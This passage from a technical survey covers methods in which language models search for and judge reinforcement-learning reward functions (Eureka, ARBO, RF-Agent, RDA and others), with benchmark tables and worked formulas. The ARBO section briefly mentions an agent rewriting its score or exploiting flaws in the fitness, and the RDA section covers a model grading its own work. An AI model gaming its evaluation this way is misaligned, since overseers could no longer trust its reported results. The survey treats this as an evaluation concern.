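$H_{n-1}$ is the record of every reward tried so far, with its fitness. The rule $\phi$ selects the part of that record to give the language model. The rule $g$ turns that part and the task description into the next reward, $R_n$. Training an agent with $R_n$ and scoring the result gives the fitness of $R_n$, which goes into the record.

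In Eureka, $\phi$ selects only the best reward from the last batch. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a population of rewards and breeds new ones from its fitter members.

### A small pool and three roles

*R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of the five best rewards found so far and gives the language model three sets of instructions. As the "Explorer", the model is given the best reward and a random one from the rest of the pool, and writes a reward with a different structure. As the "Guardian", it is given only the best reward and makes cautious repairs, such as rescaling a term. As the "Evolver", it combines the best reward with another from the pool.

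Each of the five rounds produces 16 candidates. The first round has no roles. In the next four, the Explorer's share is 12, 8, 4 and then 0 candidates, and the other two roles split the rest equally. The whole search trains 80 candidates, as many as one Eureka search does.

The instructions change what the model writes. On a robot-hand task, the Explorer's rewards scored 4.9 on average, the Guardian's 18.8 and the Evolver's 17.7. But the pool has to be small. With 16 rewards instead of five, a four-legged robot's speed fell from 7.26 to 3.84, probably because the model then built on weaker parents.

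Chang and colleagues also varied the size of the search. Success on the last task below means handling a pen with two hands.

| Rounds × candidates | Total | Four-legged robot | Robot hand | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 6.08 | 19.1 | 60% |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 6.57 | 20.9 | 75% |
| 3 × 16 | 48 | 5.76 | 20.6 | 65% |
| 5 × 16 | 80 | 7.26 | 23.4 | 90% |

Five rounds of eight used fewer training runs than three rounds of 16 and did better on all three tasks. This favours more rounds over larger batches, whereas there was little difference between one round of 80 and five rounds of 16 in the comparison with Claude Opus 5. The two comparisons used different tasks and language models. Each score above comes from retraining five times with one final reward, so it doesn't show how much results would vary if the search were repeated.

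### Searching a tree

*RF-Agent* arranges all past rewards in a tree, where each reward is a child of the one it came from. One round has four parts:

1. **Select.** Starting at the root, the search moves to the most promising child, then to that child's most promising child, until it reaches a reward with no children.
2. **Expand.** The language model writes new versions of that reward. It can change the terms, change the weights, borrow from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, reason about the series of changes that led here, or write something unlike the rewards on other branches.
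3. **Train.** Each new reward gets a full training run.
4. **Update.** The results change the values of the rewards further up the tree.

The most promising child $s$ is the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q(s) - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}} + \lambda \left( \sqrt{\frac{2 \log(N_{\text{parent}} + 1)}{N(s)}} + v(s) \right).$$

$Q(s)$ reflects the scores of the reward and its descendants, and $N(s)$ counts visits. $v(s)$ comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to train an expert policy, which helps early on, when nearly every score is zero.

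Suppose one child has the top value of 1 after eight visits, another has 0.6 after one visit, and their parent has nine visits. Leaving out $v$, the children score 1.30 and 1.46 with $\lambda = 0.4$, so the search tries the less-visited child. With $\lambda = 0.1$ they score 1.08 and 0.81, so it returns to the child with the higher value. $\lambda$ falls during the search, which gradually shifts it from exploring to refining.

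With 80 candidates per task and GPT-4o, *RF-Agent* reports an average normalized score of 2.68 on seven Isaac Gym tasks, against 2.00 for Eureka and 1 for the human rewards. Most of the lead over Eureka comes from the cabinet-opening task, where the human reward barely beat the sparse one. On the other six tasks, the averages are about 1.34 and 1.19. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, the lead on those six tasks is larger, at about 1.25 against 0.83. The two-handed tasks had a budget of 512 candidates. *RF-Agent* lists as a limitation that tree search still needs many training runs, even though it makes better use of them.

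### Separating structure from numbers

Language models are often better at deciding which terms a reward needs than at setting its constants, as GPT-4's changes on the throwing task suggest. *R\** (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the two tasks. The language model first evolves the reward's structure by mutating rewards and exchanging whole modules between them. It then writes several "critics", short programs that compare two stretches of recorded behaviour and pick the better one. The search fits the reward's constants to these choices.

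A standard way to do this, which Li and colleagues used when they rebuilt the method, is the Bradley–Terry model. If a reward gives totals of $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ to two stretches, the model predicts that a critic prefers $A$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{R(B) - R(A)}}.$$

If the critics prefer $A$ but the reward function scores $A$ at 3 and $B$ at 4, the predicted probability of that preference is only 0.27, and the fitting procedure changes the constants to raise it. Fitting uses existing recordings, so the search can try thousands of settings without training a policy for each.

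The numbers can only be as good as the critics. According to the plain-language summary of *R\**, the method keeps a comparison when at least three of five critics agree. If every critic must pick one of the two stretches, at least three will always agree, so the rule can discard a comparison only if critics may also call a tie.

According to the summary, the method learns faster and reaches higher final success than Eureka on eight manipulation tasks. Li and colleagues' rebuilt version, which had 128 candidates per task, achieved 85% success on one catching task and 0% on another. Its average over ten tasks was 64%, well below Eureka's.

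Other methods tune the numbers in a reward function with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next setting. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* combines this with reuse of similar reward terms. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* also removes redundant candidates before simulation, because a language model tends to repeat itself when a task is well defined. Li and colleagues object that the statistical model needs many full training runs before it becomes useful.

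### ARBO: reading the whole record

In a tree search like RF-Agent's, most past trials never appear in the language model's later prompts. Li and colleagues logged such a search on seven two-handed tasks and found that 77% of its 684 candidates neither became the best so far nor appeared in a later prompt. These candidates' scores still helped steer the search away from weak branches, but the model could not use their code, training curves or error messages.

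Li and colleagues' own method, ARBO (Agentic Reward Black-box Optimization), keeps the full record and lets a language model with command-line and file tools decide what to read. A round works as follows.

1. A fixed schedule tells the model either to start a new design or to refine the best reward. The first five rounds are for new designs. After that the model refines, but if 20 rounds in a row bring no improvement, the schedule calls for up to five more rounds of new designs.
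2. The model searches the record, which holds every past reward with its score, the training curve of each term and any error message. It also reads its own notes from the previous round.
3. It writes a batch of rewards, replaces its notes with new evidence and one hypothesis per candidate, and submits the batch.
4. A separate program trains a policy on each reward, scores it and adds the results to the record.

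The model can read the fitness code but cannot change it, start a training run itself or edit past results. These restrictions prevent the crudest form of cheating, rewriting the score, but they would not block a reward that exploits a flaw in the fitness.

Li and colleagues compared ARBO with five other methods, using MiniMax-M2.7 as the language model for all six. Each method could try 72 candidates per task for walking robots and 128 for every other task. On the ten two-handed tasks, ARBO averaged 91.8% success and the other methods averaged 70.7%, a reported relative gain of 29.9%. The gain over Eureka, the strongest of the five, was 16%. After 64 candidates, ARBO had already passed every other method's final result, so it needed roughly half as many training runs on these tasks. Each candidate got only one training run, so luck probably raised all of these best scores.

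In a second test, which was to keep a small simulated power grid running for four weeks, ARBO scored 192.8% above the average of the other methods. This percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on where the scale puts zero. The scale runs from −100 to 100, and zero is the score for doing nothing. The number of scenarios completed, out of 16, is more informative. ARBO's policy completed the most, the policy from ShinkaEvolve, a general method for evolving programs, completed a few, and the others completed none. The policies had not trained on these scenarios, but the searches had used them to choose rewards.

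ARBO also led on walking robots, but by a smaller margin. It finished slightly behind the average of the other methods on traffic signals, where feedback arrives at every step.

With the extra reading, ARBO's model processed about 177,000 tokens per candidate, 45 times as many as Eureka's. This can be worthwhile when a training run takes an hour, but not when it takes seconds.

### Which parts of ARBO matter

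Li and colleagues tested seven reduced versions of ARBO on one task from each of the four domains. On average, these versions lost 29.6% of ARBO's gain, with losses ranging from 6.0% on traffic signals to 57.7% on the power grid. On every task, withholding past results reduced the gain more than withholding the model's notes. Having a retrieval system choose which records the model saw also reduced the gain, but usually by less.

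Replacing the framework with an ordinary coding agent, given the same task, language model and budget, removed most of the gain on the power grid. So did preventing ARBO from starting new designs. Access to tools alone therefore does not explain the result. The language model also matters, since ARBO achieved almost nothing with one that was not built for step-by-step reasoning.

### Why the rankings disagree

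Three of these studies compared overlapping sets of methods. The first two rows show scores on Isaac Gym tasks, normalized so that the human reward scores 1. The third row shows success on two-handed tasks.

| Study | Language model | Candidates | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent | R²E | ARBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RF-Agent* | GPT-4o | 80 | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.68 | – | – |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | 80 | 1.46 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.49 | – |
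| Li and colleagues | MiniMax-M2.7 | 128 | 79% | 66% | 71% | – | 92% |

In each of the three studies, the team's own method ranked first. Eureka ranked last in two of them and second in the other, where it ran with four candidates per round instead of 16, which allowed up to 32 rounds. If more rounds help as much as Chang and colleagues' results suggest, the smaller batches may explain its higher rank there. The order of the older methods therefore seems to depend on settings and tasks as much as on the search strategy.

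### Cheap tests before full training

All the methods in the table give every working candidate a full training run. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* that retraining each policy from scratch is too burdensome, so they evolve the reward and the policy together. As in population-based training, part of a good final policy's skill may then come from training on earlier rewards.

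Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, keep the fresh starts but put cheaper tests before them. Their robot has to cross a room with up to 20 people in it. A population of eight rewards goes through three stages:

1. **Ranking recorded trips, for ten generations.** A simple rule ranks recorded trips by success, then progress, then collisions. A reward scores well if it ranks the same trips in a similar order. This takes minutes and no training.
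2. **Short training, for 16 rounds.** Each reward trains a small policy for 8,000 steps, and the language model revises the reward using the results.
3. **Full training, for three rounds.** Each reward trains a full policy for 10 million steps, again with revisions.

This comes to 24 full runs, compared with 232 if every version in all three stages had been fully trained. Zhao and colleagues report that the search took 9.2 GPU-hours, compared with 36 for CARD, an earlier method that screens rewards by ranking and then fully trains every one that passes. The robot reached its goal in 93.2% of trials, compared with 91.4% for CARD, 86.7% for Eureka and 89.4% for a hand-written reward. But it spent 7.7% of its time in places where people were about to walk, up from 4.2% with the hand-written reward.

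Most of the improvement came before full training. The rewards from the first two stages gave a 92.9% success rate. The third stage, which used more than 99% of the search's training steps, reduced collisions from 5.9% to 4.5% but increased timeouts from 1.4% to 2.3%.

EvoNav relies on the assumption that rewards that do well in tests that use little compute also do well after full training. As evidence, Zhao and colleagues show that score distributions look alike across the stages. This is weak support, because two stages can have identical distributions even if the best rewards in one are the worst in the other. Comparing how the same rewards rank in each stage would test the assumption directly.

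The ranking test can accept a bad reward function or reject a good one. The corridor robot's oversized step bonus would pass if none of the recorded trips showed a robot pacing in front of the door. A useful exploration bonus might fail because it gives wandering trips a higher reward than direct ones.

### When a filter is worth using

Suppose a full run takes one hour and the budget is 80 hours. Without a filter, the search can train 80 candidates. If it instead filters them by training each for six minutes and then giving only the best quarter a full run, each candidate takes an average of $0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35$ hours, so the search can try 228 candidates in the same time.

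If 5% of all candidates are good, the unfiltered search fully trains four good ones on average. The 228 candidates include about 11.4 good ones, but the filter rejects some of them.

| Share of good rewards that pass the filter | Good rewards that get a full run |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10.3 |
| 50% | 5.7 |
| 35% | 4.0 |
| 25% (no better than chance) | 2.9 |

The filter can therefore discard half of the good rewards and still be useful. In general, it helps when the share of good rewards that pass is greater than $c + p$, where $c$ is the fraction of a full run's compute that the short test uses and $p$ is the share of all candidates that go on to full training.

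This calculation treats the filter's mistakes as random, which they often aren't. Suppose one reward brings the agent to 20% success after six minutes and 60% after an hour, while another gives no success for 15 minutes and then reaches 95%. The first scores higher on the short test. The test will also reject every other reward that starts slowly, and testing more candidates won't fix this.

In Sorg's fishing world, for example, a 5,000-step filter would favour rewards for eating worms, even if the full run were long enough to make fishing worthwhile. A designer can check for this by giving a few rejected candidates a full run.

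### Changing what the agent observes

A lower threshold makes such mistakes less likely. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) sets it at a success rate of only 1% to 5% after a short run. Candidates that pass then get three full runs. On the easiest task, a candidate that fails trains for 500,000 steps instead of 3 million.

The LIMEN method searches over the agent's observations as well as its reward. Each candidate is a pair of programs, one that computes what the agent observes and one that computes its reward. In each round, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrites a pair from an archive. The archive keeps the best pair for each combination of observation size and reward complexity, so that both simple and elaborate designs survive. A search covers 30 candidates.

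Some tasks need this wider search, which covers observations as well as rewards. In a grid world where the agent had to put one object next to another, searching only for a reward led to 19% success, while searching for both led to 99%. On a longer task across several rooms, searching for both raised success from 1% to 85%. The standard observations there did not show clearly how objects related to one another, and no reward could supply that information. For a robot arm following a moving target, the reward was the limiting factor, and searching only for observations led to 0% success.

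On the robot arm, however, searching for a reward alone reached 70%, while searching for both observations and a reward reached only 45%. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that overly complex observations lowered the joint search's result. The joint search also had to find two good programs within the same limit of 30 candidates.

Such small searches depend heavily on luck. In five repeats on the task across several rooms, two searches found pairs with 76% and 69% success, while the other three stayed below 10%. The 85% figure comes from retraining the best of these results. On the robot arm, the winning pair averaged 67% over three runs during the search but only 45% over ten new runs.

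## Using human or model judgement as the fitness

The searches described so far scored agents with a predefined metric, such as success rate. Many tasks have no good metric. Hazra and colleagues, who built REvolve, wrote a driving score based on speed, distance from the planned route and collisions. In heavy simulated traffic, a human driver who completed all 1,000 steps scored 0.75, and an agent trained on REvolve's best reward scored 0.68 even though it lasted only 135 steps on average.

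When a task has no metric, a search can use human or model judgement as the fitness. People can compare recordings of trained agents or describe what is wrong with one. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can do both, and a language model can write the missing metric as a program. The rest of the outer loop can stay the same.

### People choosing between clips

REvolve used human judges on three tasks: driving a simulated car, making a humanoid run, and opening a door with a robot hand. In each of seven generations, GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, each used to train one agent. Evaluators then watched pairs of clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and chose the better one or called a tie. They also ticked boxes to mark what was satisfactory and what needed work, and a template turned the ticks into sentences for GPT-4.

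To turn choices into a fitness score, REvolve uses Elo ratings, as DeepMind did for its game-playing agents. Every reward starts at 1500. If rewards $A$ and $B$ have ratings $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the expected result for $A$ and its new rating are

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}, \qquad \sigma_A' = \sigma_A + 32\,(f - E_A),$$

where $f$ is 1 if the evaluator prefers $A$'s clip, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose $A$ has 1600 points and $B$ has 1500. Then $E_A$ is 0.64. If the evaluator prefers $A$, it gains $32 \times 0.36 \approx 11.5$ points and $B$ loses as many. If the evaluator prefers $B$, the ratings move by 20.5 points the other way, to 1579.5 and 1520.5. An unexpected choice therefore changes the ratings more.

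Ten people each judged 20 pairs per generation, for 1,400 comparisons in all. Each new reward appeared in at most 25 comparisons on average, because evaluators also compared new agents with old ones. For two equally good agents, the win rate over 25 comparisons has a standard error of 10 percentage points, or about 70 Elo points, so small differences in rating may be due to chance.

The human work still took much less time than the training. Watching 1,400 pairs takes 23 to 31 hours if the clips play one after the other, while training seven generations of driving agents took about 350 hours on 16 GPUs. With a simulator as fast as Eureka's, which could train 80 candidates in less than a day, the evaluators would be the bottleneck.

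Hazra and colleagues also ran REvolve with numerical fitness, and Eureka with both numerical and human-judged fitness. For the final test, new evaluators compared the best agents from each method.

| Search | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve, human judgement | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, numerical fitness | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human judgement | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
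| Eureka, numerical fitness | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

With both methods, agents earned higher ratings on all three tasks when human judgement was the fitness. For REvolve, the rating gaps mean evaluators should prefer the human-judged agent 57% to 60% of the time. A human driver was rated 1586, just above REvolve's best driving agent.

More surprisingly, agents from the human-judged searches also did better on the numerical fitness, which the other searches had optimized directly. This may be because GPT-4 received human comments on the agent's behaviour in those searches, rather than training statistics. Since the selection method and the feedback both changed, it is unclear from this experiment which helped. Running a search with human comments but numerical selection would separate their effects. Each result also comes from only two runs.

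### Telling the model what looks wrong

A person can also guide a search without giving scores. In one experiment in *Eureka*, GPT-4 wrote a single reward per round to make a humanoid run, and a person watched the trained agent and replied in everyday language. The first agent moved in squat jumps, so the person asked for running. The second waddled like a duck with its torso low, and the third hopped on one foot. The fourth reward left out an earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person asked GPT-4 to restore it. The process took five rewards, compared with up to 400 in an ordinary Eureka experiment.

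The printed code suggests one reason progress was slow. After the first comment, GPT-4 added a reward for "alternating leg movements", but the term is the difference between two joint angles at each moment. A robot can earn this reward by holding the joints apart, without alternating its legs. The person could see the odd gaits but did not comment on the code, and GPT-4 kept the term in every later version.

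Twenty students who had not worked on the project then watched two videos in random order, one of this humanoid and one of the humanoid trained on Eureka's best reward, which the search had selected for forward speed. A large majority preferred the humanoid developed with written feedback, although it ran slightly slower. Eureka describes the preferred gait as safer and more stable. Viewers evidently cared about something that forward speed did not measure. But all 20 students judged the same two agents, so the study doesn't show how often written feedback would produce a better gait.

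### Racing in Gran Turismo

In REvolve, a person has to watch every agent. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian et al., 2025) gave most of that work to a model. (The lead author is Michel Ma, not Eureka's Yecheng Jason Ma.) The benchmark was GT Sophy, a Sony racing agent that beat top human players using a reward designed by experts. The new system received a one-sentence goal, to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. It used one car on one track, and each round had five steps.

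1. GPT-4o writes ten rewards.
2. A filter keeps the five that agree best with the judge's earlier choices.
3. Each of these trains an agent for a fifth of the usual training time.
4. GPT-4.1 compares all ten pairs of agents, and a Bradley–Terry model turns its choices into a ranking.
5. One of the researchers watches the top agent and writes comments for GPT-4o.

After four rounds, an agent trained with the final reward for the full time. A full run takes about ten days on one GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so the 20 shorter runs in a search take about 40 days in total on the same equipment.

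The final agents started last in four-lap races against 19 computer-controlled cars. An agent counted as finishing last if it had more contact with other cars, or spent more time off the track, than the worst of five Sophy agents. This rule favoured Sophy, whose agents passed by definition. The team repeated each version of the search ten times.

| Version | Agents within the limits | Better average finish than Sophy |
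|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five rewards per round, without human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The full method can therefore beat an expert-designed reward, but it usually doesn't. If GPT-4.1 had chosen at random, training five rewards per round would have been no better than training one. The full method did better, but differences of 10 to 8 and 3 to 1 could easily be chance. The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 past choices to be clearly better than guessing and each search collected at most 40.

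Replacing the human comments with a language model's descriptions of the agent's behaviour had a much larger effect. GPT-4.1 still picked the best agent in every round, but seven of the ten final agents exceeded the limits. Automatic selection reduced the human work to one comment per round, but those comments were still needed.

Ma and colleagues also asked for two unusual behaviours, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. According to human viewers, a single search produced each behaviour, but there was no established agent to compare the results with.

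### How well the racing judge agreed with people

A full recording of four laps lasts 10 to 30 minutes. GPT-4.1 gets only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever is shorter, so a collision on the last lap cannot affect the choice between the two agents. It receives the video in 15-second clips, along with data from the game for each frame, and describes how each agent drives. A language model then reads all the descriptions and picks the better agent.

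To check these choices, ten people who knew the game judged pairs of agents from ten of the rounds, using video alone. At least two people judged each pair.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 78.5% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1, video and game data | 74.1% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1, game data only | 71.5% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1, video only | 63.0% | 67% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the agreement rates. It assumes that one agent in each pair really is better, and that each person picks it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two people agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

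$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.785,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.88$. A model with accuracy $v$ agrees with a person at the rate $vq + (1-v)(1-q)$, and solving for $v$ gives the other rows.

With 100 pairs, each agreement rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so GPT-4.1 with both inputs may be as reliable as a person. Most of its ability came from the game data, and adding video raised agreement by less than 3 points. Such a judge should work well when the simulator already records what matters, such as contact with other cars. It is less suited to faults visible only in the video, like an ugly gait. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may be better at judging video.

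### Metrics that a language model writes

Another way to replace the fitness is to have a language model write it. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, a system called LEARN-Opt receives only written descriptions of the robot and its goal. The language model proposes a way to measure success, then writes one program that computes it from recorded behaviour and another that ranks the candidates. The system does this three times, and the resulting "analyzers" vote on which reward produced the best agent. The model writes them only once, so judging further agents takes almost no computation.

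The experiments used five standard tasks for which people had already defined metrics, which allowed the results to be checked. Another version of LEARN-Opt used those metrics instead of its own, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the self-written metrics. The table gives averages over ten searches, after retraining on each final reward with new random seeds. Higher is better in the first three rows, and lower in the last two.

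| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt, own metrics | LEARN-Opt, given metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet, share of steps open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Balancing a pole, error × 1,000 | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 6.88 |

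Self-written metrics greatly reduced performance on the four-legged robot and the quadcopter, but made little difference on the humanoid and the cabinet. On the pole task they did better on average than the given metric, but results with the given metric varied widely. With either metric, the average search did worse than the original reward on every task.

The best of the ten searches beat the original reward on most tasks, so the study recommends running several. But it used the human-defined metrics to identify the best one. Someone without such a metric would also have to rely on the analyzers to choose the best search.

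The study also tested the analyzers directly, on 150 sets of trained agents from three of the tasks. The vote was less likely to match the human-defined metric when each analyzer was asked to combine more metrics. Adding analyzers helped, but having more than three made little difference.

Voting helps most when the voters make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time about which of two agents is better, the majority is right 78% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% if they all make the same errors. LEARN-Opt's analyzers come from the same model and description, so if the description leaves something out, all three may miss it.

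### When the writer is also the judge

The risk of shared errors is greater when one model both writes the reward and judges the result. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system that uses GPT-5 for both. GPT-5 splits an instruction into subtasks and writes rewards for them. After training, it looks at recordings of each agent, scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains each score. RDA selects the reward with the highest average score and uses the explanations to guide the next revision.

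In one task, a humanoid had to walk behind a package and push it to a target with its hands. An early agent moved the package to the target by leaning on it with its torso. GPT-5 detected the poor hand contact and changed the reward so that moving the package was rewarded only if both hands were in place. Over five rounds, a separate rating of how well the behaviour followed the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, although the success rate had reached 100% early on. Eureka's reward, which was never revised using images, scored 0.28 on this rating, and some agents trained with it threw the package.

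GPT-4.1 gave these ratings from videos on a scale of 1 to 5, and Lee and colleagues converted each one to a number between 0 and 1. The averages for both groups of tasks were as follows.

| Tasks | RDA | Eureka | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

RDA's success rate on the humanoid tasks was 42%, slightly below Eureka's, so its advantage there was in how the robot did the task. That advantage appears to come mainly from the visual feedback. On two tasks chosen for closer study, adding this feedback to a version of Eureka raised the rating from 0.35 to 0.82. A full search took 240 to 360 GPU-hours for each humanoid task, nearly all of them for training.

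GPT-5 sees the reward code and the value of every reward term as well as images, and it is instructed to cite those values as evidence. A badly written term can therefore mislead the judge as well as the agent. A likely example is the package task, where GPT-5 concluded that hand contact was weak partly because the contact reward never came close to 1. In the revised code that Lee and colleagues print, each hand's contact score is roughly $e^{-5d}$, where $d$ is its distance in metres from the centre of the box's rear face. A palm pressed firmly against the box 25 centimetres from the centre would score only about 0.28. The notes on the revision don't list this formula as a change, so the reward GPT-5 reviewed probably used it too. GPT-5 may still have been right about the contact, since the images showed the robot leaning on the box, but the low scores were poor evidence that contact was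 weak.

Images can also leave out relevant behaviour. GPT-5 received 20 stills per query, and a humanoid episode can last 500 steps, so a brief kick could fall between two stills. Lee and colleagues list the model's limited grasp of fine visual detail among RDA's weaknesses.

They used GPT-4.1 for the final ratings to reduce the bias of a model grading its own work. This is only a partial safeguard, because both models come from OpenAI and may overlook the same things. No people rated the videos. Human ratings of a sample, like those Ma and colleagues collected for the racing agents, would show how far GPT-4.1's ratings can be trusted.

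## How machine-designed rewards differ from human-written ones

Searched rewards are usually compared with rewards written by experts, so the comparison depends on how experts write them. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, also cited in *Eureka*, in which 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Designers who work this way are in effect running an outer loop by hand, and like any search, it can fit the reward to the particular learner they use.

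### How people fit rewards to one learner

Booth and colleagues call a reward $R_1$ overfit if some other reward $R_2$ exists for which

$$F_{\text{used}}(R_1) > F_{\text{used}}(R_2) \quad \text{but} \quad F_{\text{all}}(R_1) < F_{\text{all}}(R_2).$$

$F_{\text{used}}$ is the average fitness with the learner the designer used, and $F_{\text{all}}$ is the average over a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments.

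To see how much the learner matters, they returned to the hungry-thirsty domain, with episodes of 200 steps. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards under several settings, and agents using four different algorithms on 107 rewards. Under each condition, they ranked the rewards by fitness, the number of steps without hunger over all of training. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of rewards, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The last column converts tau into the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, ignoring ties.

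| Change of learner | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO to A2C, another policy-gradient algorithm | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO to Q-learning | 0.13 | 57% |
| PPO to DDQN, a deep version of Q-learning | −0.04 | 48% |

Knowing which of two rewards works better with one learner therefore helps little in predicting which works better with another. One reward was 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 runs of 400,000 steps, agents with this reward spent an average of about 12,600 steps not hungry when the discount factor was 0.99, and about 94,300 when it was 0.8.

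Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since each ranking is based on ten agents per reward. The most extreme gap between DDQN and A2C was 232,055 steps against 107, but it shrank to about 139,000 against 15,000 in 30 further runs. Ranking the rewards twice under identical conditions would show how high tau could be given this noise.

### Thirty experts and one small task

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, most of them graduate students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain task reward, but 97% of the participants shaped it.

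The overfitting test covered the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts. For 15 of them (68%), a discarded reward did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure may overstate the problem, because "clearly better" meant only 20,000 more steps without hunger out of a million, and participants tried about four rewards each. A typical person therefore had about three discarded rewards, each compared under three algorithms, which gave about nine chances to fail the test. Some gaps were much larger than 20,000, however. With DDQN, one participant's discarded reward scored 138,092 and the submitted one scored 1,031.

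Fifty-three percent of participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts, mainly because they rated how good each situation was without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant gave −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, and 0.3 for being only hungry, since that is better. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. A trip to the food risks a thirsty walk back at −1 per step, and when the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching it before getting thirsty.

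Searched rewards can have the same faults as human-written ones, so when the two differ, the mistake may be in either one.

### What a correlation between two rewards measures

The simplest way to compare two rewards is to compute both on the same steps of experience and correlate the results. *Eureka* does this with every step of a training run on the searched reward. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two rewards at step $i$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their averages, the Pearson correlation is

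$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}.$$

It runs from −1 to 1. The value can be low even when the rewards favour the same behaviour, as in the corridor robot example. Reward A below is the plain task reward. B and C each add a potential-based term to it, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The potential is minus the number of steps left to the door in B, and plus that number in C.

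| Move | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, 4 steps from the door | 0 | 1.3 | −1.3 |
| Forward, 3 steps away | 0 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Forward, 2 steps away | 0 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Through the door | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Back, 3 steps away | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Back, 2 steps away | 0 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Back, 1 step away | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

If each move occurs once, the correlation is 0.10 between A and C and −0.76 between B and C. But walking straight to the door is the best policy under all three reward functions. Even under C, which rewards every step back, the direct walk returns −3.27, while endless pacing returns −4.

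A high correlation can be just as misleading. If the task reward is given a bonus of 0.2 for each forward step, the direct walk is still best, but a bonus of 0.5 makes the robot pace back and forth. These two rewards have a correlation of 0.97 over the seven moves. The correlation would be exactly 1 in a training run where the robot never stepped back, because the run would contain none of the backward moves that pacing requires.

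Correlation also ignores scale and added constants. Adding 1 to the task reward at every step leaves it perfectly correlated with the original, but the robot should now stay in the corridor forever, for a return of 10 instead of 4.17. Doubling a reward never changes the best policy, though it can change how well an algorithm with fixed settings learns.

Some measures correct for part of this. The EPIC distance converts both rewards to a standard form that cancels potential-based shaping before computing their correlation. The filter in the Gran Turismo search compares a reward with a judge's choices between recorded drives. If the reward ranks $P$ of $N$ pairs the same way as the judge, its alignment score is $(2P - N)/N$, so 80 matches out of 100 give 0.6. The score depends on how the reward ranks longer stretches of driving, not on its value at each step.

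### Eureka's weakly correlated rewards

On the nine Isaac Gym tasks, most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones and trained better policies. The average correlation was lower on harder tasks with more variables. The Eureka paper suggests that human rewards are further from the best possible on such tasks, which leaves more room for different, better ones. But more variables also mean more ways to write an equally good reward, so the correlation might fall even if the human rewards were excellent.

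A few of the better rewards had negative correlations, which *Eureka* presents as evidence that the search can find principles that run counter to human intuition. The printed code gives a mixed picture. For opening a cabinet drawer (correlation −0.30), the reward was

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + 20d} + e^{-20(l + r)} + e^{20x},$$

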